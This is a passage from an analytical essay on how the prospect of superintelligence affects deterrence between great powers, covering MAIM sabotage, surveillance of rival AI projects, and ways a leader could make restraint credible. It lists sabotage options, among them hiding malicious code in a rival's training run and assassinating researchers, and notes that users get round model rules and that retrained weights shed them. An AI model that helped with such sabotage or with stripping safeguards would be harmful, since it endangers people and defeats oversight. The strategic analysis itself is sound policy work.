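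Deterrence also gets more complicated. The Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence institute, describes a shift from a two-sided nuclear order to a more volatile one involving the United States, Russia and China. If each of three powers wants an arsenal as large as the other two combined, at most one can have it. They don't need arsenals that large, because a secure second strike depends on how many weapons survive an attack. But a country that fears two rivals acting together will want more weapons than either rival thinks it needs. A third party could even gain by provoking a war between the other two. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) revisits this old fear.

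### Losing without being conquered

Everything so far concerns whether B can take what A already has. But B could also outgrow A without fighting, as MacAskill pointed out.

Suppose A and B start with equal economies. B's AI systems and robots double its output every year, while A's output doubles every ten years. After a decade, A is twice as rich as before and nobody has invaded it, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to about 0.2%. If B also claims the rest of the solar system, A's share may never recover. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts a similar outcome for Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal but little AI industry. The paper compares this to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which happened without a military defeat, partly because the country couldn't afford to keep up with the United States.

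Fearon's argument doesn't rule out a reason to strike, because it is about whether AGI would let a state conquer or coerce its rivals. If A's values are easily satisfied, a secure second strike and a small share may be enough, but if its values are unlimited, a small share means losing almost everything.

A could threaten nuclear war to stop B's growth, but B would have little reason to believe the threat. In Fearon's auction, A can outbid B when A's survival is at stake, but no single factory or mining claim would endanger it. By the time B's lead was large enough to frighten A, A might have no threat left except a war that would destroy A too. A would need a way to slow B down much earlier, such as sabotaging its AI projects, and both sides would have to believe that A would take the risk of using it.

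## Can threats to sabotage a rival's AI project keep the balance?

A power that can't stop its rival from growing might still be able to stop the one project it fears most. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or *MAIM*. Under MAIM, if a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Every state expects this, so none makes the bid.

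States have reason to sabotage a rival's AI project because the rival could dominate them if it alone controlled a superintelligence, or ruin them along with itself if it lost control of one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought AI projects were so easy to sabotage that the great powers were already in a state of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They wanted governments to make it more stable.

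A's sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A would first spy on B's projects, then quietly spoil training runs, then attack data centres openly with cyberweapons, and only then bomb the data centres or the power stations that supply them. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that A could assassinate leading researchers or hire criminals in B to cut fibre-optic cables. At the top of the ladder, A could set off a nuclear weapon high above B to destroy electronics across the country.

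Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set several conditions for stability. Both sides should know the steps of escalation and each other's readiness to take them, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They should develop cyberattacks that can stop a project without bombs, and build data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill few people. They also need to know enough about each other's projects to spare the ones that only serve ordinary customers.

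### A threat that A would want to carry out

In the models of preventive war, A attacked because B could not credibly promise to be generous once it was strong. MAIM doesn't solve that problem but uses it to deter B. If B's rise depends on a project that B chooses to start, and B knows that A would rather attack than let the project finish, B has a reason not to start. A's threat is believable because A would have no guarantees under B's permanent rule.

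Nuclear threats are harder to believe. Once B has destroyed A's cities, A gains nothing by destroying B's, so strategists have long had to explain why A would retaliate. But A would be acting after an attack, so it wouldn't have to guess what B intended, and if its submarines were safe, it could wait until it was sure it had been attacked. Retaliation isn't the core of MAIM, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out. A has to act before B has harmed anyone, based on a judgement about what B's project will become, because if A waits until it is sure, it may no longer be able to act.

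Sabotage also does much less damage than a nuclear attack, so it has to succeed more often to deter. Suppose B can make one attempt at a lock-in and loses nothing by trying unless A stops it. Under the payoffs in the earlier example, B could get up to 12 from peace and almost 20 from a lock-in that A failed to stop.

| What B loses if A stops the attempt | A deters B if it would succeed more often than |
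|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 (the war in the earlier example) | 67% |
| 12 (everything B could get from peace) | 40% |

If A only wipes a training run, B loses little and can try again. If A has an 80% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, B has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

A also can't easily show B what it is able to do. It can parade missiles through its capital, but if it reveals a flaw in the software that cools B's data centres, B's engineers will fix the flaw. B may therefore underestimate the threat until A carries it out.

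### Will a rival expect to lose everything?

Delaney reduces the case for MAIM to three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. The first, which Delaney considers about 70% likely, is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second, about 60% likely if the first is true, is that China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage. The third, about 60% likely if the first two are true, is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three claims are true.

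Delaney counts China as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. Whether that happens depends on the gap between the two countries' AI systems, since reaching superintelligence a week earlier would do little for the United States. No decisive gap opens if progress is too slow, but China may not notice until too late if progress is too fast. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond.

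China's leaders would also have to believe that such a gap was coming. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. In a CNAS report on superpowers and AGI, Jacob Stokes concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing. But he doesn't think it guides China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

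Stokes also examines five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power, and finds limits to each: faster economic growth, control over the world's information, new weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and political upheaval. A state with AGI would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than other means. A Chinese official who agreed with Stokes might see no reason to attack.

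MAIM depends on the opposite expectation, which Wildeford describes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The first country to get superintelligence could use it to build still better AI and to improve its cyberattacks and cyberdefences. Better defences would rule out the cheapest kind of sabotage, so China would have to be convinced early, while the evidence was still weak. Delaney's 70% seems reasonable for what China would believe once the American lead was obvious, but by then sabotage might be much harder.

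### Will it act, and can it do enough damage?

China might prefer to catch up rather than sabotage American projects. It has no need to attack if it can steal or quickly copy the leading American models. It may also fear a violent response, especially to a strike on American soil. Governments already use cyberattacks in peacetime, but no nuclear power has bombed another's commercial data centres to slow its AI research.

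Delaney replies that what seems thinkable can change quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Data centres have already become targets in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its war with the United States. But Iran was already fighting, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attack is weak evidence of what China would do in peacetime.

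Cyberattacks are much more likely. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage from the CNAS report in which Stokes suggests that a state behind in the race might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks a cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But he is considering sabotage of an AGI that already exists, which makes sense only if the leader hasn't yet used it to secure its position. For MAIM to prevent a lock-in, the sabotage might have to come much earlier.

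The main dispute is whether sabotage short of war could do enough. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit the other's AI industry hard enough without nuclear weapons. If a country would have to use nuclear weapons, he added, its rival's arsenal should deter it from carrying out the threat.

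Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approved, they said, so governments should turn those threats into a stable form of deterrence.

This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. Delaney answers Mazarr more directly. Most of the computing power for advanced AI is in fairly few places, and moving it underground or spreading it out would take the United States time and money. China could use that time to catch up, even if its attacks destroyed little. It could also hide malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so. American commanders might then be afraid to use the system in a war.

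So instead of destroying B's AI industry, A may only need to delay B's best systems or make them untrustworthy until A's own are nearly as good. The RAND objection is much stronger if A is too far behind to catch up, because A would then have to keep delaying B indefinitely.

### Will the leader back down?

Delaney expects Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. A deal might also be possible, because if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI projects too. But American leaders may refuse to look weak, or they may think China is bluffing, since many of its "final warnings" have come to nothing. Delaney suggests they could save face by saying they had slowed down because of their own safety concerns.

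Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months and the United States doesn't back down. The United States might then continue in protected data centres or retaliate. Delaney doesn't estimate how often this would lead to war. Delaney also thinks Russia may have even more reason for sabotage than China, because it can't compete in AI as China can. If Russian agents secretly cut cables, the United States might blame China.

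The 25% may underestimate MAIM, because Delaney's definition makes the second claim true only if sabotage actually delays American development, and a fully effective threat would never have to be carried out. If American leaders expected sabotage and expected to give in to it, they might not race in the first place. But Delaney notes that they might instead race in secret, which would be harder to deter.

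### What the rival can and can't see

Spies and satellites can count chips, data centres and power stations, but these are poor measures of progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said it had surprised them. AI Frontiers recommends also tracking algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data, but these are easier to hide than buildings.

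A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence services can report it. They would have to watch many laboratories, each possibly with several sites. Spying may be easier for China for now because security at American companies is lax. American spies would find Chinese laboratories harder to penetrate, though Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

Monitoring a rival can itself cause trouble. A spy who learns how close B is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so B can't tell whether A is spying to keep the peace or to steal its secrets. B also has a reason to pretend it is behind. If A discovers the deception, it will have even less reason to trust B's next reassuring report.

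Suppose A's intelligence service notices 90% of real bids for lock-in but mistakes 10% of ordinary projects for bids. If there is a 5% chance that B is making a bid, an alarm raises that chance to 32%. About two alarms in three are false, but 32% is far above the 8% at which A preferred even a war in the earlier example. If the service raises no alarm, the chance falls to 0.6% and A can wait.

Suppose A could stop a bid by sabotage and would lose only 0.1 by doing so, compared with 7.6 from a lock-in. A would then sabotage B whenever the chance of a bid was above 1.3%. If that chance was initially 20%, it would still be 2.7% after A's spies had found nothing. A would therefore sabotage B without any evidence against it, although A wouldn't start a war.

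Similarly, in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden military programmes, the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that has no such programme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the ease of sabotage as the basis of deterrence, but it could therefore also make attacks on innocent projects more common.

Those attacks would also weaken deterrence, because B gains less by holding back if A might attack anyway. As Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe standing still. If each act of sabotage lowers B's payoff by 2 and A stops 90% of real bids, B does better by holding back only if A would attack an ordinary project less than half the time.

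### Proving that there is nothing to find

B could try to protect itself by inviting inspectors, but it would have to prove that it was hiding nothing. The inspectors could visit every data centre on B's list and learn nothing about one that B had left off. Arms control has worked best for things that are hard to hide, such as missile silos, or nuclear tests that shake the ground. A large data centre is also hard to hide, but inspectors would have to know what its chips were doing, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a system that is secretly loyal to B's rulers.

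Some contributors to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control unsuitable for AGI. One alternative is an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a monitored international system for computing and models. If a state built dangerous AI outside it, others could use collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, intervene alone. This would make ordinary projects much easier to check, but finding projects outside the system would still be hard.

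Stokes recommends that the United States track both the ingredients of AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. Tracking performance could reveal progress that came from better algorithms, as in DeepSeek's case. But B may not have released the system that matters most, and outsiders can't test an unreleased system without B's help.

Even with perfect information about B's computers, A might not know when to act. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. Under MAIM, A would have to act by the end of the second phase, but Stokes warns that the phases could blur together. A common suggestion is to act when AI systems take over the work of improving AI, but B could gradually hand over that work and add computing power, so that no single step seemed worth provoking a crisis over.

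Delaney replies that a threat can deter without an exact limit. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired. A could also make its limits clearer by starting with small cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate. These are good answers if A gets several chances to respond, as NATO does when it ignores one incursion and reacts to the next. But A might ignore the step that made B's lead permanent.

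Lock-in is harder to catch than AGI because it may not require a distinct project. B's rulers could reach MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" in small steps, or B could outgrow A with ordinary AI systems that it also sells abroad. A would have to choose between sabotaging B's whole economy, which would look like war, and losing its own influence.

MAIM might also prolong the uncertain period before AGI that Sarah Kreps considers most dangerous. If the threat worked, that period could last for years. Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about whether this period or the race itself is the greater danger. A long delay would help if the two governments used it to make AI safer and develop ways to check each other's projects, but otherwise it would mainly give them more time to make mistakes.

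### Does a standing threat calm reciprocal fear?

AI Frontiers describes how MAIM could produce the spiral that Schelling feared. If B expects A to attack once B looks close to building superintelligence, B may attack first, perhaps to destroy A's means of sabotage.

The danger depends on how much harm the first blow would do. Under Acemoglu and Wolitzky's rule, suppose that striking alone is worth 0.8, as before, but that being hit first costs only 0.5 because the victim soon recovers. Waiting is then best if the chance of an attack is at most 29%. If the delay would let the attacker win permanently, the −100 game applies again, with its limit of 2%. Sabotage can therefore be fairly safe while neither side is close to a decisive lead, but very dangerous when one might be.

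Sabotage can also create a lead. If A delays B's AI project by a year and keeps working on its own, A gains a year on B. B then can't tell whether A is protecting the balance or trying to win. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own. The saboteur would have to slow its own project too for the sabotage to look defensive.

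The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* is a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but they sabotage each other rather than just threatening to. Later versions of the model add repeated rounds, which might restrain both countries, as well as pre-emptive strikes and new "wonder weapons".

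Repeated sabotage could be dangerous even if each act seemed safe. Suppose A has to damage B's projects twice a year for ten years, and each attack has a 5% chance of starting a war. The chance of at least one war is 64%. At 1% per attack, it is still 18%. MAIM is much safer if fear of sabotage prevents nearly all bids than if A has to keep attacking for years.

Both sides would also have to stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, so that rivals can see inside them and don't need bombs to stop them. But a government that wanted to protect its companies from theft would have to close some of the gaps its rival relied on, and the rival might attack before they closed.

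Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend the opposite approach, which is to make the US AI industry more resilient. They draw this idea from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, though, because threats of sabotage can't deter a state whose project could survive it. If B could achieve lock-in, making its projects more resilient could make A less safe.

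A standing threat of sabotage therefore seems more likely to make mutual fear routine than to remove it. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, it could still be better than no understanding at all, because frightened governments will probably consider sabotage anyway. An agreed escalation ladder could at least keep them from mistaking a cyberattack for the start of a war. Stokes wants AGI on the agenda of American talks with China, and those talks would be a natural place to discuss such a ladder.

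Delaney thinks that reliable ways for the two countries to check each other's projects could make a lasting slowdown possible, and that both would then have good reason to develop them. Whether that outcome is worth the risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help make AI safe, and how much worse a shared future would be than one under American control. Someone who dreads nuclear war above all might prefer to let the United States race alone. China's leaders would probably not agree to that unless they had reason to believe the winner would leave them alone.

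## Can the leading actor prove that it will not impose its values?

A rival that expected the winner to leave it alone would have much less reason to sabotage or attack. B, the leader, might therefore promise A a secure place in the world that B is about to dominate. In the preventive war example, A fought because B could hand over only the present period and had no reason to share anything later. Suppose B now also promises A a fixed share of every later period, on the condition that A does not attack.

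If war would destroy 20% of everything, A keeps the peace if it can count on about 37% of the later periods, as in the earlier example. If war would destroy 80%, a share of about 5% is enough.

A will discount B's promises according to how much it doubts that B will keep them. The table shows how confident A has to be.

| Share of later periods that B promises | If war destroys 20% | If war destroys 80% |
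|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% sure | 6% sure |
| 50% | 74% sure | 11% sure |
| 37% | Certain | 14% sure |
| 10% | A attacks anyway | 53% sure |

B can partly make up for A's doubts by promising more. But the more it promises, the more it gains by breaking its word, which gives A more reason to doubt it.

### Promises that cost something

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could make a promise not to impose its values believable. They define restraint as not threatening rivals' survival, even with AI systems that would make it easy. They think this would serve the United States' own interests, because a war with China would be terrible for it even if it won. At some points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

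Anyone can claim to be peaceful, so B has to back its claim with something costly. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts costs by when a government incurs them and whether it can avoid them.

| Kind of cost | When B pays | Example | Would it restrain an aggressive B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Disgrace after a public pledge | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
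| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on a gesture | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | A deposit | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

The paper's appendix explains these answers with a simple game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader gains nothing by crushing its rival. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it.

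In the example with a war that destroys 20%, B gets 8 from war, 12 if it keeps its promise of 37%, and 19 if it breaks that promise as soon as it can. A restrained B, which would keep the promise, would pay up to 4 to avoid the war, while an aggressive B, which would break it, would pay up to 11. So if a restrained B burns money to show that it is peaceful, an aggressive B will burn just as much, and A learns nothing. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

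Tying hands works differently, because it changes what B will want to do later. Let v be what an aggressive leader gains by breaking its promise, and let m be the penalty for breaking it. If m is at least v, even an aggressive leader keeps its word, and the rival doesn't need to know which kind of leader it faces. In the example v is 7, so the penalty must be at least seven times everything A and B have between them in one period. If war would destroy 80%, a share of 5% is enough to satisfy A, and B gains only 1 by taking it back. The prospect of a devastating war therefore reduces what B has to promise and makes the promise easier to keep.

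A promise can reveal B's real aims only in an unusual case. If B is aggressive, it may worry that A will catch up if B leaves its advantage unused. If that would be worse for B than war, and the penalty for breaking the promise is at least v plus the cost of war, B will refuse to promise and accept a war now. A would then know B's aims but would have to fight it.

### What weakens a promise over time

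B has to make its promise today, but A needs B to keep it after B has become far more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it. Foreign governments would no longer be able to punish B much. And if AI makes B's economy many times larger, a fine that would ruin B today might be trivial by the time B has to pay it.

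B would still lose something, since it would have to rule as a hated tyrant instead of growing rich in peace. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough by itself.

The *type shift problem* is that B's aims may change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more as dominance comes within reach. In the appendix, A holds back only if the chance that a restrained B turns aggressive is at most c/L, where c is what A loses by going to war and L is what A loses if B crushes it. Suppose B promises A half of every later period. Peace is then worth 10.5 to A if B keeps its word and 1 if it doesn't. If war destroys 20%, c is 2.5 and L is 9.5, so A tolerates up to a 26% chance that B turns aggressive. If war destroys 80%, A tolerates up to 89%.

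In the appendix, B's aims can change only once, but a real promise has to hold under one government after another. Suppose that in every period there is the same chance that B turns aggressive and takes everything from then on. If B has promised half and war would destroy 20%, A keeps the peace only if that chance is below about 1.8%. If a period is a year, B's restraint would have to last 57 years on average, which few governments can promise. If war would destroy 80%, A would keep the peace even if the chance were almost 30% a year.

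### Rules for AI systems and their users

The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest suggest that American developers could write the same principle into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The systems would then refuse to help overthrow a foreign government, even if the US government asked them to.

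Developers can't yet make systems reliably refuse prohibited requests. Users find ways around the rules, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to ignore the rules. A would also have to check that B's known systems follow the rules and that B has no secret systems. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make discoveries that B's engineers could later turn into weapons.

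Limits built into AI chips might stop B from developing the most threatening abilities. That technology may need several more years of work, and it wouldn't prevent the misuse of innocent discoveries either.

AI systems also help build their successors, so for a guarantee to last, each system would have to refuse to work on a new one that lacked it. Developers would then give up some of their ability to correct a system's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

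Other measures would bind the people who use the systems. A president could appoint officials with a long record of respecting sovereignty, publish the procedure for removing a restriction from a military AI model, and let more members of Congress see the most secret weapons programmes. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

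Rules that bind only the US government might not reassure China. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. New rules could also backfire by making the weapons they cover seem nearly ready.

None of these measures comes close to a penalty of 7. They seem more useful against a change of aims, because a newly aggressive president would have to replace officials, rewrite specifications and get round Congress. That would take time, and A might notice.

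### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three stronger devices, which they consider speculative and far outside anything the United States would accept today.

B could place valuable assets in *escrow* with a third party, which would keep them if B broke its promise. But if B got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the day after. B could instead house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. It would never need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if B attacked A. B might raid the host at the same time, but it would then have to succeed against both targets. It is harder to make the deposit valuable enough, since almost anything B could hand over today might be worth little to it later. Patell and Guest wonder whether prized historical artefacts would work, since AI can't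 make more of them.

*Active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of B's arsenal, and A would need to know that B wasn't building ordinary weapons elsewhere. The weapons would also need a reliable test for whether an attack had taken place. B would gain by making the test register an attack that hadn't happened, and A by making it miss a real one. A missile that disabled itself on entering A's airspace would be much harder to fool, since it would only need to detect its location, but B couldn't use it to retaliate against A.

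Under *automatic degradation*, B's first strike would itself trigger the punishment, for example by cutting the power to B's military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked in a similar way. After a complaint of serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so nobody had to gather a majority to punish Iran. But a false alarm could cripple B when it had not attacked, and A would have a reason to fake one. B could also build new systems without the cut-off.

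### When the promise is about values

This kind of restraint protects A's survival, but B could respect A's borders and still spread its own values everywhere else, and even win over A's young people. If A's values are unlimited, A might value its own territory less than even the 5% share that would prevent a war destroying 80%.

B's leaders may also be sincere now but change their minds after they win. Today they need allies and have to consider what A might do, so they have practical reasons to tolerate A's way of life. Once those reasons are gone, they or their successors may decide that A's way of life is wrong and that they shouldn't let it continue. Careful moral reflection could lead to this change as easily as greed could.

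B could make its promise not to impose its values permanent by building it into the AI systems that enforce its laws. Patell and Guest warn that the same technology could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. To prove that the promise was permanent, B would also have to prove that it could lock in principles, which would give A another reason to worry.

A would also be asking B to stay open to changing its mind and to commit to leaving A alone, and these requests conflict. The first gives A less to fear, since A's arguments might one day persuade B. But if B can change its mind about everything, it could also decide to stop leaving A alone.

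The most promising compromise is probably for B to lock in one narrow rule, such as never taking A's territory or its agreed share, and leave everything else open. A could help build the AI systems that enforce the rule, or A and B could give those systems a mixture of their values. Either way, B couldn't break its promise without replacing the systems. Someone would still have to interpret the rule. A would have little protection if B could reinterpret it, but if nobody could, B could never intervene, whatever A did to its own people.

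### Strategies that need less trust

B can also discourage an attack without persuading A that B's intentions are kind. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to do this into denial, punishment and inducement.

Denial means making an attack likely to fail by hiding, hardening or duplicating the targets. B has to pay for most of this in advance, and A can then attack whichever weak point remains. Denial also works badly against very cheap attacks, such as some cyberattacks, because they may be worth trying even at poor odds.

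Punishment means threatening to retaliate. If B threatened only A's AI industry, a losing A might gladly sacrifice it to destroy B's more valuable one. So B has to threaten something worse, and A has to believe the threat. If A expects to hide its part in the attack, the threat may not deter A.

Inducement means making peace attractive enough, for example by sharing technology or being more open about B's projects. Mueller cautions that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions over words. B can also withdraw rewards, just as it can break its promise of a share. Rewards work best when A keeps receiving them for as long as it behaves well, and when the agreement gives both sides little reason to cheat.

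These approaches can conflict. B can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure A, and the technology it shares may help A attack. Tracing covert attacks and keeping spare capacity cause few such conflicts. The approaches can also help each other, because anything that makes war less attractive to A reduces the share that B has to promise. But if B relied on denial and punishment alone, A might stay peaceful and still lose everything.

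In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr asks the potential attacker to show restraint too. The United States and China would each formally promise not to attack the other's AI programme, and the United States would avoid using its new abilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate anyone. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, so he adds good intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience against attacks, accidents and misuse. In his view, MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making first strikes routine.

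A's promise not to attack is no easier to believe than B's promise not to dominate, because a desperate A would break it. Mazarr's argument therefore depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which gives anyone absolute dominance. Such gradual progress would make a sudden attack less tempting, but it might not save A's values, because a country can slowly lose its influence without ever having a good moment to fight.

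The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller assumes less about how AI will develop. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, and keep its long-term options open. The strategy isn't meant to win the race or slow it. The advice is for the country usually thought to be ahead, but it may suit the one behind even better, because if A can survive B's lead, it doesn't have to trust B as much. But the strategy helps only against attack and coercion, and B could still outgrow A.

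A later RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", would more directly help make promises credible. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the United States would invest in sharing AI's benefits and in technology to verify that countries keep their agreements. But one of the strategy's stated aims is to secure "U.S. geopolitical advantage", which Chinese officials may find hard to reconcile with restraint.

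Some proposals do not rely on the leader's promise. AI Futures' *AI 2040* imagines a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. Countries would also deliberately keep their computing power where rivals could destroy it. Nobody would then have a lead large enough to need a promise, but the leader would have to agree to give up its lead. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust between the two countries. A would still need to check that B's brakes worked, but that is easier than checking what B's leaders will want in twenty years.

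### When partial reassurance is enough

The leading actor will find it hardest to convince a rival of its restraint if the rival is sure of the worst, but Patell and Guest argue that real rivals are unlikely to be that sure. China might doubt that an advantage large enough to destroy it is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it that way. China might also expect to catch up later, in which case American restraint would only have to last until then. The United States would only have to reduce China's fear enough to keep it from attacking.

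The example shows how much this could help. Suppose B may fail to achieve lock-in next period. If it fails, the odds in a war stay even and B leaves A the bare minimum. The table gives the share of later periods that A must be able to count on if B succeeds, after allowing for A's doubts that B will keep its word.

| Chance that B achieves lock-in | If war destroys 20% | If war destroys 80% |
|---|---|---|
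| 100% | 37% | 5% |
| 50% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 24% | None |
| 10% | 8% | None |

The reply is convincing for rivals for whom war would be devastating, as a nuclear war would be for the United States and China. Even if A thinks lock-in is as likely as not, a promise it barely believes could be enough to keep it from attacking. If A thinks it could win without much destruction, though, uncertainty does much less to prevent an attack unless A thinks lock-in is quite unlikely. A's uncertainty may also shrink as B gets closer to success, so B would need its strongest guarantees just when it had the most to gain by breaking them. B might not find out that its reassurances had failed until A attacked.

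So far, the two governments have offered each other mostly talk. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026). An aggressive government could say all of this as easily as a restrained one. But Patell and Guest think regular talks still have some value, because each meeting gives a rival new evidence about whether the other side's aims have changed.
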